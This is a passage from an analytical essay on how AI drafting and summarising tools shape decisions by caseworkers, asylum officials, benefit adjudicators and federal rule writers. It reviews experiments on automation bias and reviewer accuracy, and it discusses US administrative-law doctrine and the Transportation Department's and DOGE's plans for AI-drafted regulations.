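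The information on a screen can influence a decision even when it includes no recommendation. Pokharel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 458 people recruited online chose between the same pairs of St. Louis households. Some saw only the household data, while others also saw a label predicting a low, medium or high risk of renewed homelessness. The predictions nudged undecided participants towards the household with the lower risk and strengthened the preferences of those who already leaned one way. If the hardship tool opens with "Recommendation: refuse" in a box and puts the doctor's note behind a tab, the vendor's designer has made a similar choice about what the caseworker will think of first.

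### How many decisions the draft settles

These influences could add up, as in this invented example. Suppose the hardship fund receives 10,000 applications, and its caseworkers would approve 6,000 (60%) without the tool. The tool's draft differs from the caseworker's unaided view in 1,500 cases. It recommends refusal in 1,000 cases the caseworker would have approved and approval in 500 the caseworker would have refused.

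Suppose also, for illustration, that caseworkers correct 40% of these drafts, going back to the decision they would have made on their own. Researchers have measured real correction rates in several settings. The other 60% of these drafts lead to 600 extra refusals and 300 extra approvals, so the drafts change the outcome in 900 cases. Approvals fall to 6,000 − 600 + 300 = 5,700, or 57%.

The general formula is:

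**share of cases settled by the draft = d × (1 − c)**

Here d is the rate at which drafts differ from the official's unaided view, and c is the rate at which officials correct those drafts. In the example, drafts changed the decision in 9% of all cases (0.15 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.09). The approval rate moved by only three points because two thirds of the changed decisions were extra approvals and refusals that cancelled out. A manager who watched only that rate would miss them.

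Suppose someone redesigns the template so that each draft begins with a list of missing documents, and the number of drafts that recommend refusal against the caseworker's view rises from 1,000 to 1,400. If caseworkers still correct 40%, another 240 tenants are refused help, and the approval rate drops to 54.6%. The by-law, the caseworkers and the applicants are the same, and the person who moved the list may only have wanted to make the letter tidier.

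The correction rate may also depend on whether the draft is an approval or a refusal. If caseworkers corrected only 20% of the 1,000 unwelcome refusals but 80% of the 500 unwelcome approvals, the overall rate would still be 40% and the draft would still settle 900 cases. But 800 of those would be refusals and only 100 approvals, and the approval rate would fall to 53%. Caseworkers might well correct drafts this way if an improper payment got them into more trouble than an improper refusal. An office should therefore apply the formula separately to draft approvals and draft refusals.

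Logs of edited drafts aren't enough to calculate these numbers. In the original example, caseworkers change the outcome of 600 drafts, or 6% of the total, which the vendor could present as 94% accuracy. Caseworkers would also change 6% if drafts differed from their views in only 600 cases and they corrected every one. The drafts would then determine none of the outcomes. If drafts differed in 3,000 cases and caseworkers corrected a fifth, they would again change 6%, but the drafts would determine the outcome in the other 2,400. To find d, the office would need some caseworkers to record a decision on a random sample of files before they see the drafts.

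A draft may change the outcome of a case for a good reason, such as by pointing out a bank statement that the caseworker would have overlooked. Two caseworkers might also have disagreed about the file without any tool. The formula measures only how often the outcome depends on the draft, so someone still has to read a sample of those cases to judge whether the tenants got better decisions.

### Interpreting and verifying in Canada's AI register

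In their study of Canada's AI register, Das and colleagues conclude that tools for searching, summarising and drafting shift officials' discretion "from interpretation to verification". In the hardship office, an official would go from reading the file and working out whether this tenant's need is exceptional to checking that the draft has the right dates and cites the right section of the by-law. The researchers add that this shift makes interpretations more uniform and narrows the range of views in casework and policy analysis.

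They reached this conclusion by reading the register, which lists each system's name, users, purpose, capabilities, data sources and intended results. One researcher coded these descriptions using an existing framework that covers algorithms, office procedures and human discretion. All four researchers then discussed the codes and settled disagreements, but they did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed. They also counted omissions as evidence, such as when an entry described a document-classification tool without mentioning possible errors.

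The tools behind the claim include CANChat, a chatbot that the broadcasting regulator uses and several other departments have adopted or adapted. An entry for such a tool can show that it produces summaries, but not that officials have stopped reading the originals, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to front-line practice. The shift to verification is therefore a plausible interpretation of what the tools are for. To observe it, someone would have to watch officials at work or compare how long they spend reading the file before and after the tool is introduced.

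Of the systems in the register, 44% were still in development, so their use could not yet be observed. The register includes only 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. Chinook, a tool the immigration department has used in processing visas and permits, is not listed under that name. About a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses.

The register is more informative about who builds the tools. Departments developed 43% of the systems themselves and outside vendors 38%, with Microsoft responsible for 46 systems. A member of parliament can use this information to work out whom to ask about the choice of model. The register is less helpful for the later steps, because a description of a system's purpose and capabilities needn't include the system prompt, the template or the order of items on the screen. If the hardship tool had an entry, it might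 read "summarises applications and drafts letters for review by staff", which would be accurate both before and after the template change that cost 240 tenants their rent.

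## Whether an official who reviews a draft still makes the decision

Officials who corrected every draft they disagreed with would still be making the decisions, regardless of what went into the drafts. Experiments now give some idea of how close reviewers come to doing this, but most tested students or people recruited online on tasks with a right answer. They are therefore better evidence about checking facts than about using discretion.

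### Which mistakes reviewers catch

A default judgment is a court's ruling for one side because the other side never responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments a year in debt collection cases. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

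They then built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the relevant lines of the file. To test it, they trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave a randomly chosen group access to it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (a gain of 5.3 percentage points) and 25.9% faster. The assistant helped most where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, students who had it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt.

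Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes. For each requirement, they accepted only a few that students working alone avoided, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from these mistakes. There were too few defective cases to show much more. Assisted students rejected nine of the 11 cases with fatal defects, and unassisted students rejected eight. Both groups missed three of the six cases in which the debt buyer hadn't proved that it owned the debt.

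Much of the improvement came from students no longer rejecting valid paperwork, whereas the court's problem is accepting defective requests. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had fatal defects, but the court had rejected none for any of the reasons the audit covered. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that the assistant would stop the court from granting judgments it should refuse.

The students also had more time than court staff do. The published averages imply that unassisted students took nearly six minutes to check a case's seven main requirements, and assisted students a little over four. The assistant brought beginners close to the pace of the court's attorneys. An attorney who has four minutes could use the assistant to check more thoroughly, or could accept its recommendations and finish in two. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely on it too much after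 weeks or months of use, and they are planning a year-long study with the court.

A reviewer can check most of the Los Angeles requirements by looking for a particular fact in the file. Reviewers do much worse at catching mistakes in how a rule was applied. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and included the kinds of errors that language models make.

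Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But when recognising an error required understanding the rules about which emissions count, they caught only 31%, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

A caseworker at the hardship fund would probably notice if a draft got the tenant's rent wrong, but might well miss that it counted a flatmate's savings as the tenant's, because every number would match the file. If drafting tools move officials from interpreting to verifying, as Das and colleagues think, officials will check facts fairly well but miss mistakes of interpretation, which are harder to spot.

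People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so the time they took did not show whether they had noticed an error. A small bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. This is a reason for an agency not to staff a pilot only with enthusiasts, although the survey covered fewer than half of the participants, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

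### Trials with serving officials

Between May and December 2024, the British Home Office piloted two tools with the people who decide asylum claims. One summarises asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries and summarises what it finds. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers both pilots.

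The summary tool had 60 users in the first phase of its pilot and 45 in the second, and 15 decision-makers in each phase worked without it. Users reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. In the search tool's pilot, 50 people used the tool and 30 did not. Users saved 37 minutes per case, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Quality assessors looked at a sample of decisions from each pilot and upheld similar proportions of those made with and without the tools.

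Before the summary pilot began, specialists read every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected applicants, but the pilot therefore could not show whether decision-makers would notice a bad summary. In an office without such a check, the same error rate would put 90 bad summaries in front of decision-makers for every 1,000 claims.

The pilot was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on quality. Participants logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without, and the assessors checked only a sample of them. Even if they had checked every case and found fault with 10% in each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about seven percentage points, so a rise in faulty decisions from 10% to 15% could easily have gone unnoticed.

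The timings came from the participants' own logs, and the Home Office had picked offices that were available rather than typical. Only 26 of the first 60 users answered the first survey. Six answered the second, too few for the department to use. In interviews, none of the users thought that a summary had influenced their decision. That is mildly reassuring, but people may not notice such an influence.

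The evaluation's figures imply that people took about 72 minutes over a transcript without the tool and about 49 with it, but the evaluation doesn't establish why. Users may have read the whole transcript and found it easier to follow because they already knew the outline of the claim. Some told interviewers that the summary worked as a refresher, which fits this explanation. But they may instead have read less of the transcript. A log of which pages each person opened would help distinguish these explanations.

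The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer on 20 April that the Home Office had not yet rolled out the summary tool, and he gave the 9% from the 2024 pilot as its error rate (*Asylum*, Norris, 2026). The tool became operational a week later. Norris then told Parliament that decision-makers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document. The department was still setting out how it would evaluate the tool in operation.

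A trial in Colorado measured more of what officials did with a draft. When someone who has left a job claims unemployment benefit, an adjudicator often has to send the claimant or the former employer questions about why the job ended. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's labour department on a tool that suggests topics and drafts these questions. Claimants' data could not leave the department's systems, so the team used an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and trained it further on the work of experienced adjudicators.

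Eight serving adjudicators tried the tool on real claims that the department had already decided. They worked with it one week and without it the next, and produced 788 drafts in all. Members of the department's quality team then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. The quality team did not clearly prefer the drafts written with it. The questionnaires were slightly longer with the tool, at 4.3 questions on average instead of 3.8. It helped adjudicators confirm that there was little to do on simple claims, but on complex ones the time they spent editing cancelled out the time they saved.

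The adjudicators did review the drafts. They used 22% unchanged, discarded 1% and edited the rest. The quality team strongly preferred the edited versions to what the model produced alone. Magesh and colleagues found no evidence that the adjudicators relied on the tool too much or too little.

An official can edit a draft without deciding what should be in it, however. A claimant might mention in passing that the workplace felt unsafe. If the tool drafts no question about this and the adjudicator improves the wording of four other questions, the adjudicator will look attentive in the log, but the file may never contain the fact that would have justified the benefit. The trial measured the quality of the questions but did not follow the claims through to new decisions, so it can't show whether the tool would have changed who got paid.

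Taking part in the trial may have changed how the adjudicators worked. The quality team compared questions the adjudicators wrote without the tool with those the department had originally sent, and preferred the adjudicators' questions in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually good, or they may have taken more care because someone was studying them. They also had no backlog to clear. In an ordinary week with a long queue, the tool might help more, and officials might edit its drafts less.

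Two adjudicators reported that the tool often helped them find new topics. The quality team rated these two adjudicators' drafts well below their colleagues' when they worked without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Two people are too few to establish that drafting tools make offices more consistent, though the result suggests that an average can hide large differences between officials.

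### When people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Whether researchers find it depends a good deal on whom they test. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and could earn more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs.

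This is some reason to expect better of caseworkers than of the people who checked emissions figures. But caseworkers with three minutes per letter also have a reason to hurry. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely more on automated advice, while having to answer to others makes them rely on it less. So accountability, which depends on review, may also improve it. For example, an official who expects a tribunal to ask about the doctor's note has a reason to look for it.

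In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in a public-sector setting. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert.

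Their second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term selective adherence for this tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but no selective adherence either. A national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had broken shortly before and may have made them more careful.

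The first result supports Ascher's comparison between a model and a junior employee, since people treated the two kinds of advice alike, but it doesn't show that they examined either kind well. Selective adherence is worrying because an overall correction rate would hide it. If caseworkers at the hardship fund overturn 40% of unjustified refusals overall, they might be overturning 55% for tenants with familiar surnames and 25% for everyone else. If the drafts had treated both groups equally badly, the human review would have introduced the discrimination.

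### Whether writing with a model changes the writer's view

A draft might change a reviewer's opinion, as well as whether they act on it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden prompt instructed the model to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad.

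Compared with people who wrote alone, those whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant was critical were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without using a suggestion and took only 11.5% entirely from the model, so they weren't simply accepting whatever appeared. The effect was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

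Participants' answers to a later survey also shifted. Among those who wrote alone, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant shifted opinion about as much in the other direction. The effects are small by the usual statistical standard, but a ten-point shift from one short writing task is not trivial.

Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% of those it agreed with thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those it disagreed with. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought it had influenced their argument. This makes it hard to rely on the Home Office's interviews, in which users said the summaries had not affected their decisions. They may have been right, but they could also have been influenced without realising it.

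In 2024 Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues reported that biased autocomplete also shifted attitudes on societal issues. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier research which found that paragraph-length suggestions influence writers' opinions more than shorter ones. Simply reading a model's text can shift attitudes too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on publicly debated issues. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, and moved further when the summary was at the top of the page rather than in the middle.

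*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible account of how this happens. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could evaluate only the ideas that an opinionated assistant had selected. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its results may not apply to a more neutral assistant.

If the same thing happens in an office, a caseworker could honestly endorse every sentence of a drafted refusal letter, yet would have written an approval if they had started without a draft. Suppose the draft gives three sound reasons for refusing, all of which the caseworker accepts, but doesn't mention the tenant's new job in May. The caseworker has checked the draft and made a decision without deferring to the machine, but the draft determined which considerations they weighed.

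Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which most people don't have entrenched views, and used a strongly slanted assistant. A caseworker who has decided hundreds of hardship claims and has the by-law and the file at hand is probably harder to influence. But a caseworker may see thirty drafts a day for years, and none of these experiments followed anyone for that long.

### Citations, first decisions and planted errors

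The design of a review can make it easier or harder for people to disagree with a draft. The Los Angeles assistant first extracts passages that seem relevant to a requirement. A program checks that each passage appears in the file and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation using the passages that remain. A reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

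The Home Office's summary tool did not include references to the transcript passages behind each statement, because its designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users complained that this limited the time they saved, since they still had to search the transcript for those passages. References would probably have made checking faster and more likely.

The research that Worledge and colleagues reviewed supports their design. Free-form prose explanations have made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, but explanations that let people check the evidence can make them less likely to. In an earlier experiment, 206 law students worked with legal complaints. They needed 30% less time when AI highlighted the text, with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting may work better because it keeps people reading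 the document itself. But the Los Angeles trial compared an assistant that gave citations with no assistant, so it didn't measure how much the citations contributed.

Citations also do little to help a reviewer notice omissions. The Los Angeles files average about 55 pages, and the assistant retrieves either four or ten pages for each requirement. If it misses the page that proves a debtor's address, it will flag the address as unproven, and a reviewer will check the file. It can do this because the law lists what the file must contain. Nobody can list everything that might make a tenant's need exceptional, so a hardship tool could not flag a missing doctor's note in the same way.

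Asking officials to decide before they see the draft deals with omissions more directly, because they have to form a view from the file. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance on AI. These features make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own decision first.

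*The explanation makes sense* (2026) used this order in an experiment on political slant in the news. Its 124 participants classified each article themselves, saw the AI's classification with an explanation, and then classified the article again.

If officials had to decide before seeing the draft, they would have to read the whole file every time, which would use up most of the time the tool was meant to save. An office could limit this to the random sample of files that it needs anyway to measure how often drafts differ from officials' own views. People may also cling to an answer once they have given it, which is why Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the writing task. Deciding first could therefore make the result worse when the draft is right and the official is wrong.

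Beck and colleagues planted errors to measure how many of them people catch, and an office could do the same with its drafts. It is less clear whether planted errors also keep people alert. In that experiment, half of the participants began with three wrong figures in a row and half with three correct ones, and both groups caught about the same number of errors afterwards. But nobody told the first group that those three figures were wrong. Officials who learned the next day that they had missed a planted error might well start to read more carefully.

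Some designs probably make review worse. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer wrong figures, but their overall accuracy didn't fall because they also rejected fewer correct ones. An agency that requires officials to justify in writing why they changed a draft, but not why they accepted it, should expect them to make fewer needless changes and also fewer necessary ones. The agency could remove the imbalance by asking for one sentence of explanation in either case.

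### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies tested serving officials on cases where the law allows either decision, using drafts that recommended approval for a randomly chosen half of the cases and refusal for the rest. The hardship fund could run that test on closed files and have other caseworkers decide the same files without a draft for comparison.

Suppose caseworkers approve 65% of files with a favourable draft and 55% with an unfavourable one. If nobody does the opposite of what a draft recommends, the draft determines the outcome in about 10% of these files. The caseworkers would have approved 55% and refused 35% whatever the draft recommended. Comparing these approval rates with the rate in the group without drafts would show whether favourable and unfavourable drafts have equally strong effects.

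The test would have to run for many months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to the tool. They separate the effect of receiving assistance for the first time from the effect of habit:

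**total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect**

Measuring both requires some officials to start using the tool on the first day and others much later. Suppose that in the ninth month the gap is 30 points among caseworkers who have had drafts from the start and 10 among those seeing them for the first time. Habit then accounts for 20 of the 30 points, and a four-week pilot would have missed most of the problem. Wang and Baiocchi would also take the tool away from some people partway through, to see whether they still decide as well as colleagues who never had it. Adjudicators in the Colorado trial switched every week, so the trial could not separate these effects.

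The caseworkers would need their normal workload, because Colorado's adjudicators seem to have done better than usual when they had time and knew someone was studying them. The fund could mix the closed files into the ordinary queue if the caseworkers had agreed in advance to receive some test files and nobody sent the resulting letters. A few of the drafts should contain planted faults, such as a missing medical note. Otherwise a small gap might only mean the caseworkers were ignoring the drafts, including the useful ones.

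The year-long study in Los Angeles should give better evidence on habit, because it can show whether court staff still catch errors after months with an assistant. But it will concern requirements that a debt collector's paperwork either meets or doesn't. Finding out who decides whether a tenant's need is exceptional would take a trial on discretionary cases.

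## Whether a rule drafted by a model rests on the government's own reasons

A regulation can bind millions of people who never see the agency's file on it, so American law expects a federal agency to publish its reasons along with the rule. When a language model writes the explanation, the agency may publish reasons that none of its officials had in mind before reading the draft.

### How a federal agency makes a rule

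Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually begins by publishing and explaining a proposed rule, which anyone can then comment on. The agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones when it publishes the final rule, usually in a long introduction called the preamble. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the most important rules before publication. People harmed by a rule can sue, and a court can set it aside if it is "arbitrary and capricious".

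To repeal a rule, an agency generally has to go through the same steps and explain why it changed course. Silver's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* draws on his more than 12 years at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where he helped write a 2013 rule on how mortgage companies pay their loan officers. Among other things, the rule stops companies from tying that pay to a loan's interest rate. Seven lawyers and economists worked on it nearly full-time for over a year.

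The bureau has since considered repealing the provision on interest rates. Deleting it would take seconds, but a much stricter statute would then apply automatically. Someone at the bureau would have to notice this, decide whether it was acceptable and explain the decision.

Courts rely on written explanations partly because judges can't redo agencies' work. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that as agencies became too sophisticated for courts and Congress to oversee directly, legal review shifted to their procedures.

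### What courts can ask about an agency's reasons

Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), an agency has to defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time, even if its lawyers later think of better ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company convert shares they had bought during its reorganisation, saying that earlier court decisions required the refusal. The Supreme Court disagreed about what those decisions required. The Commission's lawyers then offered other grounds, based on its experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not consider them because the Commission hadn't acted on them. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

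*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned the content of an agency's reasons. The Transportation Department's road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the requirement after concluding that most carmakers would install belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had never explained why it didn't require airbags. Under *State Farm*, an agency also acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Ascher and Lewis point out that language models are prone to similar faults, since they may misstate a long record or play down a consideration because of the prompt's wording.

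The *Morgan* cases concerned who must do the thinking behind an official decision. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum prices that livestock dealers could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, and the dealers complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. In 1936 the Supreme Court ruled that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants could sift and analyse the evidence for him. By the time the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the dealers' lawyers had questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court said he should never have been questioned about this, because judges should not probe an official's mental processes.

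Later decisions allow such questions if there is strong evidence of bad faith. The *Morgan* cases also involved a hearing much like a trial, so the duty they describe may be less strict for an ordinary regulation.

Under these precedents, a model's carefully written preamble might survive in court even if nobody had thought it through. An agency that publishes a model's explanation with its final rule has adopted those reasons before anyone sues, which probably satisfies *Chenery*. If the explanation is accurate and covers the main alternatives, it can also satisfy *State Farm*. The *Morgan* cases usually prevent a challenger from asking whether the official who signed the rule had considered the explanation.

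Ascher and Lewis think the law requires more. An agency that bases a rule on a mathematical model must explain the model's assumptions and defend its method, and they argue that an agency using a language model should likewise explain how it chose, prompted and checked it. They also quote a federal appeals court, which insisted that responsibility for policy stays with "the agency rather than the computer". They call this analysis provisional. Their argument seems strongest where the model has helped to choose the policy, and much weaker where it has only shortened a paragraph that an official wrote.

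The May 2026 ruling on DOGE's use of ChatGPT to classify humanities grants gives some idea of how a court might react to a rule drafted by a model. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, the court alluded to the mistake of treating a model as an "independent, intervening actor". But that case was about cancelled grants, and the prompts came out during the lawsuit, whereas someone challenging a regulation might never see the prompts used to draft it.

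### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees, including division heads, senior lawyers and rule writers, attended a demonstration of Google's Gemini. The investigative newsroom ProPublica described the event in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six employees.

The presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and staff could do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, so Gemini may have written a justification for a rule that had not yet been drafted.

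By one account, the presenter called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". Preambles do contain a lot of routine material, but courts also look there for the agency's reasons, and the department lost *State Farm* because of what its explanation left out.

The following month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review. He said that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one: "We want good enough." Thirty days might be plenty to correct an outdated cross-reference, but it is very little time to decide how far apart a pipeline's safety valves should be, even if the first draft is quick to produce.

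Staff members told ProPublica that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could cause lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One thought the presenter wanted staff to "proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to letting a high school intern write the rules. Ascher's advice to generate no more drafts than staff can review would be hard to follow at a department that had lost more than 100 lawyers.

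Proofreading would have been unlikely to catch the fault in *State Farm*. Someone checking the agency's explanation line by line could have confirmed every figure about detachable seat belts without asking why the agency had not required airbags. Similarly, Beck and colleagues found that people checking emissions figures were much better at spotting wrong digits than misapplied rules.

It is unclear how far the plan has gone. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished in January. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI. But four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no such plans at other agencies, and two doubted Zerzan's claim. One thought it was "very much a marketing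 thing." The meeting notes are good evidence of what the general counsel wanted, but they don't show how rule writers have used Gemini since.

### The DOGE tool and what came after it

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* published a leaked DOGE slide deck that proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Silver writes that the slides estimated 36 hours of work to repeal one section of a regulation, which the AI tool would cut to 2.4. The 36-hour figure startled him because his own rule took well over 10,000 hours of staff time. Although a repeal needs a smaller team, he doubts that anyone could complete one in 36 hours without AI.

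Lawyers would have edited the tool's drafts. Dooling notes in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that the slides allowed them 30 minutes for each proposed and final rule. A lawyer could fix a citation in that time, but would probably not discover that repealing the loan-officer provision brings a stricter law into force.

According to the leaked material, the tool had also completed "decisions" on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks and had written all of the consumer bureau's deregulatory texts. Even after a decision that a section should go, repealing it normally requires a proposal, public comments and a final rule. Ascher and Lewis report that the expected surge of rules had not reached the White House office. Aida notes in *Ticking the Boxes* that DOGE has since disbanded.

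According to Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, people affiliated with DOGE developed a program called SweetREX, and the White House budget office rolled it out. The consumer group Public Citizen says SweetREX could pick regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and draft the final rule, with human approval at the agency's discretion. The Center for Progressive Reform says that the housing department and the consumer bureau have used it. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* mentions that the Treasury has reported its own tool, which identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

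Outsiders cannot reliably tell which published rules began as a model's draft. A well-edited draft looks like any other preamble, and Aida thinks even heavy use of AI could go unnoticed. The public would probably credit the extra detail to hard-working officials.

Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a public comment on a proposed rule about federal jobs, in which his organisation asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it had used, what the outputs were and how staff had checked them. Agencies already have to disclose the critical facts and assumptions behind a proposed rule. Ascher concedes that this duty may not cover every use of AI, but he thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to such a comment.

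A post on Notice & Comment argues that the government's standard terms for buying commercial software make it hard to compel a vendor to disclose training data or audit logs. This is less of a problem for a drafting tool, because the agency has its own prompts and the drafts the tool returned. A court would learn more about who chose the policy from these records than from the vendor's training data.

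The consequences of issuing a badly reasoned rule may also change. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether federal judges can strike down agency rules for everyone. If they can't, a rule that fails in court might still apply to people who didn't sue. An agency that wanted to issue many rules quickly would then risk less by explaining them poorly.

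### Summaries of public comments

Agencies seem to use AI more openly to read comments than to write rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that judges whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, and the Transportation Department uses one that sorts comments and detects their sentiment. Both appear in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which relays an August Bloomberg report.

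Agencies needed help processing public comments long before language models. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Coglianese recalls contractors who photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces into categories. Silver worked on a 2017 rule about payday loans that drew over 1.4 million comments, and the bureau needed what he calls an army of contractors to process them. He considers comment processing one of the best uses of AI in rulemaking because it would leave staff more time to think about what the comments say. DOGE's proposal would have left staff hardly any time for this, since it called for 0.01 seconds of human review per comment. At that rate, one person could get through all 1.4 million comments in under four hours.

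A count of supporters and opponents also leaves out much of what an agency needs from the comments, because a comment period is not a referendum. Agencies have to answer comments that raise a significant issue, even if only one person raises it. Suppose 100,000 people send a form letter opposing the repeal of a car safety rule, and one engineer writes that the agency could require airbags instead. A tool could correctly label every letter "opposes", but the agency would not learn about the alternative unless someone read the engineer's letter.

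A tool like this needs the kind of test that Ascher suggests, on comments that staff already know to be significant. If 50 of 1.4 million comments raise a point that the agency must answer, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 96% chance of containing none of them, so the tool could miss all 50 and still pass. Staff could instead add a few significant comments of their own to a test copy of the comments and see how many the tool finds.

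Prompts create a different risk because an official could tell a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments", in Aida's example. A manager can give an employee the same order, but the employee may start to have doubts while writing the rebuttal. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, quoted by Government Executive, worries that officials could have software ignore every comment that mentions race or gender.

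According to Ascher and Lewis, the federal appeals court in Washington has warned that an official who relies on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments. A court could apply that warning to a model's summaries without creating new doctrine, but a challenger would first have to obtain the summary and show that it was skewed. Student Defense, which litigates for students, has sued for records of whether the Education Department uses AI to analyse comments at all.

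### How Kingsland's data centre ordinance came about

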